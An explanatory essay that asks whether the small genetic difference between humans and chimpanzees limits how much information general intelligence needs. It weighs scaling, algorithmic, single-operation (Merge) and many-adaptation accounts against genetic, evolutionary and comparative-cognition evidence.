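# Human–chimpanzee genetic differences as a bound on the information behind human intelligence

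## The two genomes and the argument built on their difference

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. Where chimpanzee and human DNA can be aligned letter by letter, they match at nearly 99% of positions. Their minds seem to differ much more. In *The 2% Difference*, the neurobiologist Sapolsky writes that chimpanzees make tools, engage in power politics and have something that qualifies as culture, but that their behaviour is nowhere near as complex as ours. Some writers have inferred from these two facts that very little genetic information separates an ape's mind from general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason about almost anything. Following this inference requires a little genetics, for the facts, and a little information theory, for the unit of measurement.

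### DNA, genes and switches

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, adenine, cytosine, guanine and thymine, written as the letters A, C, G and T. An organism's genome is all of its DNA, about three billion letters in both humans and chimpanzees. A gene is a stretch of letters that specifies a protein, which is a chain of smaller units called amino acids. Three letters of a gene specify one amino acid. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) read the chromosomes of six ape species almost without gaps and found between 22,114 and 23,735 protein-coding genes in each, so apes have similar numbers of genes.

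Most of the genome lies outside the genes. Part of it is regulatory DNA, which controls where in the body, when and how strongly a gene works. Enhancers, for example, are stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity in particular cells at particular times. One gene often has several enhancers, each for a different part of the body. In *Evolution at Two Levels*, Carroll (2005) gives an example from the stickleback, a small fish. Some populations have greatly reduced pelvic fins. Their *Pitx1* gene, which helps to build those fins, has the same protein-coding letters as in fully finned populations, but it is inactive in the pelvic region and works normally elsewhere. Carroll infers that mutations disabled a single enhancer. Mutations that damaged the protein would have harmed every tissue that uses it, and such mutations seldom last.

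Two genomes can differ in several ways. A substitution is a position where one letter has replaced another in one of the two lineages. An indel is an insertion or deletion of a stretch of DNA, which can be one letter long or thousands. A segmental duplication is a long stretch of DNA copied to another place in the genome, sometimes including whole or partial genes. Because a single duplication can add tens of thousands of letters, the number of letters that differ is much larger than the number of events that caused the differences.

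### The split, and why half the changes are on the other side

The human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly six to seven million years ago. Yoo and colleagues, using the stretches of DNA they could align reliably, date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, from the same research effort, puts it at about 7 million. The first molecular estimate, five million years, was not far from either. Vincent Sarich made it in the Berkeley laboratory of the biochemist Allan Wilson by comparing a blood protein in humans and African apes, at a time when anthropologists favoured 20 to 30 million years, as Wilson recounts in *The Molecular Basis of Evolution*.

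A mutation begins in one individual and becomes a difference between species only if it spreads through a whole population. Some mutations spread because their carriers leave more offspring. Wilson's example is the ability to digest milk sugar in adulthood, which reached about 90 per cent within 5,000 years in peoples who depended on dairy farming. A neutral change has no appreciable effect on survival or reproduction, and it spreads or vanishes by chance. Horse and human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, differ at 43 of 287 positions, yet they fold identically and behave almost identically in tests. Sapolsky writes that genetic changes must bring some evolutionary advantage to persist. This is wrong as a general rule, and the mistake matters here because, on Wilson's account, neutral changes may well be the majority.

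Neutral change also explains why about half of all the differences arose on the chimpanzee side. If each copy of the genome picks up *u* new neutral mutations per generation, a population of N individuals, each with two copies, gains 2N*u* of them. Each new mutation has a probability of 1/(2N) of eventually spreading to everybody, because chance favours no copy over any other. The product of these two numbers is *u*, so neutral changes build up at a rate of *u* per generation whatever the size of the population. Both lineages have had the same number of years since the split, and Wilson reports that mutations accumulate at fairly steady rates in all lineages, so each should hold about half of the total.

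Comparison with a third species shows whether a genetic difference arose in the human or the chimpanzee lineage. If chimpanzees and gorillas both have an A where humans have a G, the simplest explanation is a single change in the human lineage. *Contrasting patterns of Organismal versus Molecular Evolution* (Carr, 2010) reproduces a figure from the 1970s that shows practically equal genetic change in both lineages but much more anatomical and behavioural change in the human one.

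### Bits and lists of corrections

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. DNA has four letters, so each one takes two bits. English takes fewer bits per letter than the size of its alphabet suggests, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* (Engineering LibreTexts), Michael Nielsen uses a figure of about one bit per letter.

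Suppose a reader owns the first edition of a novel of 500,000 letters, and the second edition differs from it at 100 of them. Sending the whole second edition would take about 500,000 bits. In a list of corrections, each one needs 19 bits for the position (2 to the power of 19 is a little over 500,000) and at most five for the new letter. The hundred corrections therefore take at most 2,400 bits, less than half a per cent of the book. Now suppose the printer of the second edition also repeated page 40 after page 212. This adds some 2,000 letters to the book, but the correction consists of two page numbers, which take about 16 bits.

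The conditional description length of x given y, written K(x|y), is the number of bits in the shortest description that specifies x for someone who already has y. No general method can find the shortest description, so any description we write down sets only an upper limit. For the human genome given a chimpanzee genome, the description would have to cover every substitution, indel and duplication.

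Two features of such lists matter for the argument about intelligence. First, a list is useless without the genome it modifies, and its length doesn't indicate how long or intricate that genome is. Second, about half of a list that turns a chimpanzee genome into a human one undoes changes that occurred in the chimpanzee lineage. Someone who had the common ancestor's genome would need only the changes that occurred in the human lineage.

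### King and Wilson

The idea that humans and chimpanzees are 99 per cent alike predates genome sequencing. King and Wilson (1975), in *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees*, assembled four kinds of evidence. Memorial University's course notes on the paper, *Apes and Humans are 99% similar* (2012), work through the calculations. Mary-Claire King told Science (2007) that the figure had been "heretical" at the time.

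The most direct evidence came from proteins that chemists had already sequenced in both species. Of the 2,633 amino acids compared across 13 proteins, 19 differed, or 7.2 per thousand.

Another estimate came from electrophoresis, in which an electric field pulls proteins through a gel and proteins with different charges travel at different speeds. King and Wilson compared 44 proteins and found that the human and chimpanzee versions of an average protein had a 0.52 chance of moving alike. One altered amino acid can be enough to change a protein's speed, so two long proteins can move differently even if they are nearly identical. Only about 27 per cent of amino acid replacements show up in the gel, so King and Wilson had to estimate the total number of replacements. If replacements fall at random, with an average of *m* per protein, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.27*m*). Setting this equal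 to 0.52 gives an *m* of about 2.4. The average protein in the set had 293 amino acids, which makes 8.2 replacements per thousand, close to the direct count.

King and Wilson compared the DNA itself by heating hybrid double strands, each made of one strand from each species. The worse the match between the strands, the lower the temperature at which they separate. King and Wilson took each degree of lowering to mean a one per cent difference in letters and arrived at 1.1 per cent. Antibody tests, which detect small differences in the shape of proteins, were consistent with the other results.

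Carr notes that the genetic distance between humans and chimpanzees is smaller than the distance between certain species of fruit fly that look identical, while taxonomists of the day put humans and chimpanzees in separate families. King and Wilson concluded that changes in proteins could not account for the differences in anatomy and way of life, and proposed that "regulatory mutations account for the major biological differences between humans and chimpanzees". They thought that a small number of mutations might be enough. They also suspected that rearranged chromosomes had caused much of the difference by changing the order of genes, since at least ten large rearrangements and one fusion of chromosomes separate the two species.

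King and Wilson reasoned by elimination. They had measured proteins and the overall similarity of DNA, but had not identified any regulatory change. A low rate of protein change also does not prove that the few changes were unimportant. Carroll, who largely agrees with them about anatomy, finds ample evidence that altered proteins matter for vision, digestion and defence against disease. Direct support for King and Wilson's view came in 2006, when researchers from Yale, Chicago and an Australian institute argued in *Nature* that gene regulation accounts for more of the difference between humans and chimpanzees than the genes themselves do, according to UChicago Medicine's announcement, *Most human-chimp differences due to gene regulation--not genes* (2006).

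### The argument in steps

King and Wilson wrote about bodies and behaviour in general, but others turned the similarity into a claim about intelligence. In 1997 a member of an internet mailing list remarked that humans share 99 per cent of their genome with chimpanzees and that the new code would fit on a floppy disk. Yudkowsky (1997), in *raw genome length not a good measure of organism complexity*, replied that one per cent of 750 megabytes is 7.5 megabytes, too much for a floppy, and asked whether anyone had documented the comparison. The physicist David Deutsch argues in his essay *Creative blocks* that, since humans have general intelligence and apes do not, the information for achieving it must lie in the "relatively tiny number of differences" between their DNA.

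Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ little.
2. Only part of that difference matters to the organism. The rest is neutral.
3. Only part of what matters concerns the brain.
4. So whatever separates ape from human intelligence has a short description, for someone who already has the ape.
5. So general intelligence needs little beyond an ape brain.

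Nielsen's version on Engineering LibreTexts goes from the first premise to the third without a separate deduction for neutral change. He counts the differing letters, allows two bits for each, and assumes "for the sake of argument" that half of them concern the brain, because nobody knows the true fraction. The result is 125 million bits, a tiny fraction of what it would take to list the brain's 100 trillion connections. He acknowledges that his total may be a tremendous overestimate.

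Geneticists who argue about premise 1 mainly disagree about how to count the differences. In *Relative Distance* (2005), Choi reported a difference of 1.2 per cent for single letters and a further 2.7 per cent for duplications and rearrangements. The total changes again when researchers include DNA that has no counterpart in the other genome. Even a small percentage of three billion letters is a large number of letters.

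Premise 2 raises the question of how much of the difference natural selection could have produced. At about 25 years per generation, some 240,000 generations have passed since the split. If selection can establish only a limited number of changes in that time, the part of the difference that matters may be far smaller than the raw count.

The trouble with premise 3 is that genes are not labelled by organ. Sapolsky finds hardly any brain-specific genes that evolved in very different directions in the two species, and suggests that most of the difference came from a few genes that set the number of rounds of cell division. Regulatory DNA and recently duplicated genes complicate this account, and only experiments on the developing brain can show what each of them does.

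The main views of human intelligence disagree about conclusion 4. If the human brain is roughly an ape brain with more neurons, a short instruction to keep cells dividing might describe most of the change. If human intelligence instead consists of many separate adaptations, the description is longer, but it still has to fit within the total the genomes allow. If children acquire most of what sets them apart from apes by learning from other people, a list of genetic corrections leaves out most of the difference. A critic of Deutsch on the forum LessWrong objected that his claim would fail if the mother controls gene expression in the foetus and so helps to shape its brain. However, her body is largely a product of her own genome, so much of that influence would already be on the list.

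Conclusion 5 adds the claim that if the description is short, the step from ape to human was easy. Whether that follows depends on how much of what human intelligence requires had already evolved in the ape. Nielsen grants that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what chimpanzees and humans share, but he guesses that it does not.

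## The view that general intelligence took only a small addition

People who think that general intelligence needed little beyond an ape brain agree that evolution added something short, but disagree about what it was. Some think humans got more of what apes already had. Others credit better algorithms for learning and reasoning. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky credit one new mental operation, which made syntax possible. Counting genetic differences can't settle this dispute, because the count limits the length of the added instruction, not its content. An instruction for cells to divide twice more and one to combine any two words into a unit are both short.

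The case for a small addition rests on similarities between neurons across species, as well as on the small percentage difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes. Sapolsky points out that the neurons of a human, a rat, a frog and a sea slug look the same under a microscope. They all produce signals by moving sodium, potassium and calcium through channels and pumps, and use similar chemical messengers. Most of what a brain needs is therefore far older than the split between humans and chimpanzees, and human evolution didn't have to specify it again.

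Small genetic changes can also have large effects. A transcription factor is a protein that switches on other genes, often a group of them. In Sapolsky's example, one altered letter might make such a protein switch on 21 or 25 genes instead of the usual 23, and some of those genes may encode further transcription factors. He reports that some of the clearest letter differences between the two genomes lie in transcription factor genes, though there are few of them. A few changes could therefore have reorganised the brain, but we can't tell from this how many were needed.

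### More of the same

Sapolsky's own candidate is the number of rounds of cell division. One neuron-producing cell in the embryo becomes two, then four, and after a dozen rounds there are about 4,000 cells, roughly enough for a sea slug. About 25 more rounds give a human brain, since 37 doublings make about 137 billion cells. He writes that stopping a couple of rounds early gives a brain a third as large, the size of a chimpanzee's. The arithmetic is loose, since one missing round would leave half a human brain and two would leave a quarter, but a small change in the number of rounds still makes a large difference in brain size. In the simplest version of this account, the number of rounds rose from 35 to 37.

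Some of the genes that control when cell division stops differ between the two species. On Sapolsky's account, humans needed no new kind of neuron, no more complex hippocampus (a region important for memory) and no more complex frontal cortex (which helps us postpone gratification). "The difference is sheer quantity," he writes, and new qualities emerge from the huge number of interactions between neurons. He doesn't explain how they emerge, or why more neurons gave us grammar and algebra when they might have produced only a chimpanzee with a better memory.

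In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that a genetic increase in one quantity, information capacity, is enough to produce all the differences in kind between human and ape thought. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. Physically, the increase consists of a denser cortex, the outer layer of the brain.

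Cantlon and Piantadosi consider this easy for evolution to change. The number of neurons in the cortex depends on how many dividing cells the fetus has and how long those cells produce neurons, which is longer in humans than in other primates. Selection can lengthen this existing process. By contrast, they know of no theory of how a new genetic module for grammar, or for inferring what other people think, would arise, or why it would have arisen only in humans.

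They use description length to explain how a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. A learner has found a rule in a sequence when it can describe the sequence in less space than the sequence itself takes up. For example, *abbabbabb* can be described as pairing *b* with *b*, putting an *a* in front, and repeating the result three times. This rule lets the learner continue the sequence indefinitely instead of only memorising nine letters.

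Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model that builds such rules from a few operations, including pairing, repeating and reversing. They compared the length of every possible sequence with the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Short sequences generally had no program shorter than themselves, so even an ideal learner would have found nothing to generalise. Patterns became detectable only when the model could hold more than about four or five items in memory. For instance, the repetition in ABAB can't be seen in AB or ABA. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also requires holding four things in mind at once. A species below the threshold would miss such rules in every domain, including tool use, social life and language, even if its reasoning were otherwise sound.

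This mechanism is attractive, but the threshold is low and it isn't clear that apes fall below it. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that trained chimpanzees remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did, and fell behind only at six, with 65 per cent correct against 80. So the number of items can't explain the whole difference. Cantlon and Piantadosi also count the speeds of learning and forgetting as parts of capacity. These differ more between species, but the computer model doesn't cover them.

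They also argue from the theory of computation. A machine that checks whether a string consists of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s has to keep a count, and the count has no upper limit. Computer scientists proved in the 1960s that a machine whose memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the input, can recognise only patterns that need a fixed number of memory states, so it can't do this check. On this argument, more memory brings new kinds of ability as well as more of the old ones. However, the theorem is about memory that grows with the input. Apes and humans both have finite memories, and the theorem doesn't cover doubling a finite memory.

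Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, since they are finite too. Some do better than chance at certain tasks only when they have billions of adjustable parameters, though Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge a debate about how to interpret this. They also note that in speech recognition, chess and computer vision, general methods with more computing power beat programs with built-in expert knowledge, and they suggest that evolution may have taken the same route. But those general methods succeeded because their learning procedures improve with scale, and someone who attributes human intelligence to better algorithms would dispute that an ape's brain already has such a procedure.

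### A better algorithm

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writes that human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzees' but that this "tells us very little", because most of the differences are "almost certainly algorithmic". His argument is based on evolutionary time, not DNA. Strong selection can quickly change simple features such as the size of an organ. If a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early African relative of humans with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, into *Homo sapiens*, the change would probably have taken much less than the roughly five million years it did. Presumably it also required changes that were harder to evolve.

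This inference assumes that selection for larger brains was strong for most of that time. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so selection favours a larger one only if the extra thinking leads to more food or more surviving children. If those conditions arose slowly, the length of time may reflect slow growth in the demand for intelligence, and scaling could still be the whole explanation. Cantlon and Piantadosi could make a version of this reply, since they think that human culture became steadily more demanding and that capacity rose in response.

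Yudkowsky treats larger brains and better algorithms as compatible explanations. Suppose a mutation allows a brain to do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should shrink the brain and leave the saved energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. He concludes that better algorithms increased the benefit of each addition to the brain, much as efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light. But brains would also have grown with the same algorithms if food had become easier to get or outwitting other people had become more beneficial.

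Yudkowsky also looks at differences between people. Brain size and measured IQ have a correlation of about 0.3, which childhood nutrition and illness might partly explain. The mathematician John von Neumann was many times more productive than the average scientist of his day, though his brain was less than twice the average size. Yudkowsky infers that factors other than size can make an enormous difference. His point about people is fair, but Cantlon and Piantadosi expressly make no claim about differences within a species, which may have different causes from differences between species.

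Deutsch argues from DNA in the last paragraph of the abridged version of *Creative blocks* published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). His argument depends on his earlier claim that general intelligence differs in kind from anything an ape has. He takes it to be the ability to create new explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He says apes learn useful behaviours from one another without ever understanding what they are for, and cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas in support. He reasons that if the ability is new in this sense and the small DNA difference contains it, the answer "cannot be all that difficult". He finds it plausible that "just a single idea" separates us from building such an intelligence, though it "will have to be one of the best ideas ever".

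Deutsch and Sapolsky draw opposite conclusions from the same small number of genetic differences. Sapolsky sees too few relevant differences for new mental machinery, and concludes that humans have more of the old kind. Deutsch is already convinced that the machinery is new, so he concludes that it must be simple. Neither conclusion follows from the number alone, since the differing DNA letters could encode one idea or a great many. Deutsch claims only that a single idea is plausible. His premise that the machinery is new also conflicts with Cantlon and Piantadosi's account, in which human and ape minds differ in degree and the differences in kind result from that.

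### One new operation

In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) make the most specific proposal. They attribute the structure of human sentences, which isn't visible in the order of the words, to an operation called Merge. Merge takes two items and forms a set from them. In "bought the book", it combines *the* and *book* into {the, book}, then combines *bought* with that set to make {bought, {the, book}}. Because Merge can apply to its own output, there is no limit to the size of the structures it can build.

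*The Social Origin of the Concept of Truth* quotes Chomsky's suggestion that Merge arose when a "rewiring of the brain took place in some individual", whom he called Prometheus. Berwick and Chomsky accept that many evolutionary steps came before Merge, and they treat speech as a separate matter, but they claim that Merge itself appeared in one step. If that step was a single substitution, specifying it would take 32 bits for the position in a genome of three billion letters and two for the new letter, a smaller decisive addition than in any other version of the view.

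One of their two main reasons for thinking so is that there was no time for a series of changes. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, summarise the argument in Berwick and Chomsky's book *Why Only Us* that symbolic behaviour increased rapidly between the appearance of anatomically modern humans and a single exodus from Africa around 100,000 years ago. Martins and Boeckx reply that the evidence increasingly favours several populations and several steps.

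The other reason is that Merge is too simple to have parts. Martins and Boeckx object that the simplicity of an operation doesn't tell us how many steps evolution took to produce it. Berwick and Chomsky agree in general but deny that this helps in the case of Merge. Martins and Boeckx had proposed that early humans could at first only combine separate items, and later became able to reuse an item from inside an existing structure, as when *where* moves to the front of "where are you going". Berwick and Chomsky answer that plain Merge, which covers both cases, would still have to appear afterwards in a single step, so the proposal only adds complications.

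*Minimalism in the Light of Biology* raises a more damaging objection. Syntax joins items two at a time, can apply to its own output and moves items around. The paper argues that these are separate properties, and that calling them all "Merge" makes syntax look indivisible. I would put the same point in terms of conditional description length. "Form a set" is a short instruction for a mathematician, who already has the concept of a set, but how long it is for an ape brain depends on what that brain can already do, and nobody has worked this out.

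De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) tested the argument from time in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*. They granted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and an effective population of at most 15,000, and asked how likely a suitable mutation was to arise and, once it had, to spread to everyone.

De Boer and colleagues measure a mutation's benefit by its selection coefficient *s*, where carriers leave on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else. Merge is supposed to have been a huge advantage, but people before agriculture could raise a limited number of children, so the paper considers values only up to *s* = 1, or twice as many offspring. In a population of realistic size, the chance that a single new mutation spreads to everybody is, by their formula, almost exactly 1 − e^(−2*s*/(2+*s*)).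 With *s* = 1 this is 49 per cent. With *s* = 0.01 it is about one per cent, because most slightly useful mutations vanish by chance while they are still rare.

Berwick and Chomsky hold that Merge first served private thought, so the single mutation they propose could have benefited its first carrier. If Merge had been useful only for communication, their account would be much weaker, because the first carrier would have had nobody to talk to.

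Such a mutation is unlikely to arise in the first place. A well-adapted organism has few possible improvements left, and under fairly general assumptions their benefits follow an exponential distribution, with many small benefits and very few large ones. The chance that a beneficial mutation has an effect of at least *s* is then e^(−*αs*), where 1/*α* is the average benefit. Experiments on viruses give values of *α* between 37 and 53, but De Boer and colleagues use 30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. For *s* = 1, the chance is e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion beneficial mutations.

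They then simulated the alternative, drawing successful mutations at random until the total benefit passed 1. A single mutation with a benefit that large was "exceedingly unlikely", while almost every run included at least one with a benefit between 0.1 and 0.4. Their formulas imply that the average successful mutation has a benefit of about 0.065, so a typical run needs 15 or 16 of them. Several can spread through a population at the same time, which removes the main reason for thinking that a short window allows only one.

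Viruses are a poor guide to humans, but the conclusion would hold despite a large error. Even if the average beneficial mutation raised fitness by ten per cent, only about one in 22,000 would reach *s* = 1. A single mutation with a more modest effect is still possible. In the original calculation, one beneficial mutation in 20 has an *s* of at least 0.1, and a mutation with an *s* of exactly 0.1 has about a nine per cent chance of spreading. Berwick and Chomsky could therefore argue that Merge helped only a little at first, but it would then be a weaker explanation of a sudden leap in human behaviour.

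### Predictions that separate them

If capacity changed, humans should do better than apes on every kind of task, including arbitrary ones that no special adaptation could have prepared them for, and they do, for example at picking the odd object out of three. Unrelated species with similar densities of neurons should also perform alike, and Cantlon and Piantadosi give crows and monkeys as an example. Overloading people's memory should make their reasoning cruder, and adults under such a load do switch from abstract analogies to concrete ones.

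A better algorithm could also account for much of this, because a better way of learning would help with every task. Unlike pure scaling, this explanation predicts that an ape brain with four times as many neurons would still fall well short of a human one. It also predicts important human changes in the genes that shape connections and learning, not just in those that control the number of cells. Nobody can enlarge a chimpanzee's brain to check, so the evidence has to come from genetics and anatomy.

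On Berwick and Chomsky's account, a species either has Merge or lacks it. Even the Neanderthals lacked it, so they had no syntax at all. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. If brain size were a good measure of capacity, their minds should instead have been close to human.

The limits of human grammar are harder to interpret. Cantlon and Piantadosi observe that people struggle with a sentence like "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", and they take this as a sign that memory sets the limit. Berwick and Chomsky can reply that they distinguish Merge from its use, so a person may have the operation without enough memory to apply it three times.

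Merge should also have left a change in our DNA that all living people share and Neanderthals lacked. De Boer and colleagues cite genetic studies that found few such changes, and none specifically linked to language.

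## The view that human intelligence took many separate adaptations

Merge, a larger information capacity or a better learning algorithm would each explain most of the difference between apes and humans with one change, but another view is that natural selection changed the ape mind in many ways. Grammar, reading other people's intentions, copying a skill and reasoning about hidden causes would then each be a separate adaptation, a trait that selection built up because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce. If so, the small part of our DNA that differs from a chimpanzee's has to hold a long list of instructions.

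### Grammar and the eye

The most detailed case concerns language. *Natural language and natural selection* (Pinker and Bloom, 1990) compares it with the eye. An eye has a transparent cover, a lens, a light-sensitive layer where the lens focuses, and muscles that aim it at the same point as the other eye. Almost any other arrangement of the same matter would be unable to see, so neither chance nor the growth of some other organ could plausibly have produced the eye. Natural selection can, because it keeps small changes that improve sight. Pinker and Bloom call this kind of organisation adaptive complexity, and they think grammar has it too. Grammar turns a thought with many parts into a single stream of sound, and its devices for tense, possession and embedding one phrase in another let a listener recover the thought. Foragers, for example, need tense to tell each other whether fruit is ripe,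 was ripe or will be ripe.

Pinker and Bloom were arguing against Noam Chomsky and the evolutionary theorist Stephen Jay Gould, who had suggested that language might be a side effect of selection for something else, such as a bigger brain. They accept that side effects exist, but their examples are simple things like chins and the redness of blood. They expect a brain with more neurons and no new design to be little more than a large generator of random patterns. They cite Eric Lenneberg's work on people with abnormally small brains as evidence that language doesn't require a large one. They also cite a syndrome described by the linguist Myrna Gopnik. People with it have trouble with tense, number and gender but are otherwise intellectually normal, and one ten-year-old boy who had it was top of his mathematics class.

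This evidence counts against the idea that grammar is just a product of general ability. It doesn't show that any genes evolved specifically for grammar, since a mutation can damage a skill even if the gene didn't evolve for that skill. They also argued that no general-purpose learning program could acquire a language as one task among many, and that artificial intelligence had produced none. Large language models now do this, though they train on far more words than a child ever hears.

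### Many small steps

A complex adaptation needs a series of useful intermediate stages. Pinker and Bloom propose that a parent with a grammar of *n* rules could have a child with *n* + 1, and point to pidgins, telegrams and the speech of toddlers as partial grammars that work. Listeners could have understood the first person to use a new rule with some effort, since people can understand "skid crash hospital" without any grammar. Selection could then have favoured people who understood the new rule effortlessly.

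The steps can also be small. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a variant giving its carriers one per cent more offspring goes from 0.1 per cent of a population to 99.9 per cent in a little over 4,000 generations. But his calculation leaves out the riskiest stage, before the variant reaches 0.1 per cent, when it will probably vanish by chance. Many separate adaptations would therefore require a large supply of such mutations.

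Pinker and Bloom use a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan to argue that selection can build an ability gradually even if it is useless until every part is in place. An imaginary organism has 20 neural connections, each with two possible settings, and benefits only if all 20 are right. If genes fix every setting, about one organism in a million (2 to the power of 20) succeeds, and sexual reproduction breaks up its combination in the next generation. If genes instead fix ten connections and the organism finds the others by trial and error, about one in a thousand has the right ten, and a thousand random tries give it a good chance of finding the rest. Organisms born with more correct settings succeed sooner, so selection can add correct settings one by one.

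Once most connections are innate, there is only weak selection pressure to make the rest innate, because learning nearly always supplies them. The genome therefore need not contain all 20 bits of the full design, and a complex ability can have a shorter genetic description than its finished form suggests.

In *The Big Bang*, a chapter of *The Language Instinct*, Pinker argues that language could have evolved gradually even though chimpanzees lack it. Trainers credited chimpanzees with vocabularies of hundreds of signs, but Laura Petitto, who worked on one of these projects, estimated that stricter criteria would leave about 25. The chimpanzees' strings of signs also didn't grow longer over years of training, while a child's sentences lengthen rapidly. Pinker points out that humans did not evolve from chimpanzees, so the first steps toward language could have come after the two lineages split,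 in ancestors who have since died out. He allows about 350,000 generations for these steps, which fits seven million years at 20 years per generation; the later split dates and 25-year generations give fewer. However, any step that came after the split has to fit into the human half of the genetic difference.

### One set of tests for children and apes

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues argue that the crucial adaptations were social. In their view, humans evolved to share intentions, which means pursuing a goal with someone while both know they are pursuing it together. Moll and Tomasello (2007), in *Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis*, add that regular cooperation then leads children to build powerful new forms of mental representation.

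Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this idea against the hypothesis that humans have more general intelligence. On that hypothesis, young children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of problem. If social adaptations come first, children too young for school should match apes on problems about objects but already outperform them on problems about people.

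The participants were 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Each worked through 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in all. The ten physical tasks included finding a reward after its container had moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, inferring from a noise where food was hidden, and pulling in a reward with a stick. The six social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following somebody's gaze, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do. The scores below are proportions of correct responses.

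| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causes and tools | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| **All social tasks** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Understanding goals and gaze | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

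The averages exaggerate this pattern. Children and chimpanzees tie on causes and tools only because of the stick task, a single trial in which 74 per cent of chimpanzees and 23 per cent of children succeeded. Children were ahead on the other three causal tasks, and without the stick task the averages would be about 0.80 for children and 0.63 for chimpanzees. The social learning score comes from one task with three trials, and without it the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks shrinks from 38 points to 20. The two groups were also equally good at one social task, pointing to get a hidden reward.

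Guessing also makes differences between groups look smaller in the raw scores. Where a guess is right half the time, scores of 0.61 and 0.85 mean that one group knew the answer in 22 per cent of trials and the other in 70 per cent. Lucky guesses were possible in 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

The groups were also at different stages of life. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so toddlers were matching much more mature apes on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers to test children before school had changed them. But the children had been using language for about a year, and their social scores may partly reflect what they had already learned from other people.

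Having humans test the apes seems a less serious problem. Herrmann and colleagues report that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant effect of using a human instead of another ape. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, and boldness did not correlate with social scores.

Other results support a division between physical and social skills. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical problems and better on social ones, presumably because people have bred them to live in human company. In all three species in the experiment, individuals who were better at controlling their impulses did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones. Both results would be surprising if a single capacity were behind both kinds of skill.

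Herrmann and colleagues offer an alternative to their own conclusion. Children were better at inferring both an unseen goal and an unseen cause from a noise or a shape, so the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's mental states.

### A common cause for many gaps

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) make a broader proposal of this kind in *Darwin's mistake*. They see a difference in kind between humans and other animals in almost every domain, from spatial reasoning to deceiving others. But they attribute much of it to one ability, reasoning about relations between relations. A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues say no other animal has shown this ability.

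An apparent counterexample is a matching test that several species have passed. An animal shown AA has to choose BB over CD, and an animal shown EF has to choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues object that this doesn't require a concept of sameness, because the animal could estimate how varied the sample is and pick the display with about the same variety.

An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues supports Penn and colleagues. Two baboons and two people learned to match arrays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people still did well. The baboons succeeded when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they differed. Entropy, a measure of variety in bits, explains the pattern. Identical icons have zero entropy however many there are. Sixteen different icons have four bits, but two different icons have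 only one, which is harder to tell from zero. The evidence is suggestive at best because only two baboons were tested, although Penn and colleagues cite similar results from pigeons.

Their critics doubt that the gap is innate or that it comes from a single trait. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might show more relational thought if they first had the experiences that prepare children for it. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, asks whether external symbol systems create the gap. Cantlon and Piantadosi offer some support for this, reporting that chimpanzees trained with tokens for "same" and "different" learned to compare relations more easily. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that reducing the gap to one trait is premature, and that the gap looks like a break only because our closer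 relatives are extinct.

So a long list of behavioural differences doesn't require an equally long list of adaptations. Penn and colleagues' account requires one major change in representation and perhaps a few others. The account from Tomasello's group requires some social skills that let children acquire the rest. Pinker and Bloom's account of grammar most clearly requires many adaptations.

### Where each side has trouble

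Cantlon and Piantadosi object that a view that allows a new adaptation for every human skill can explain any result and predict none. Another problem is that children learn even the arbitrary task of picking the odd object out much faster than chimpanzees, with children aged three to five reaching 90 per cent accuracy after 203 trials on average and chimpanzees after 2,208. Mathematics and chess raise the same difficulty, since both are too recent to have adaptations of their own. The usual answer is that people reuse older abilities for new purposes, but that would mean some of those abilities are quite general.

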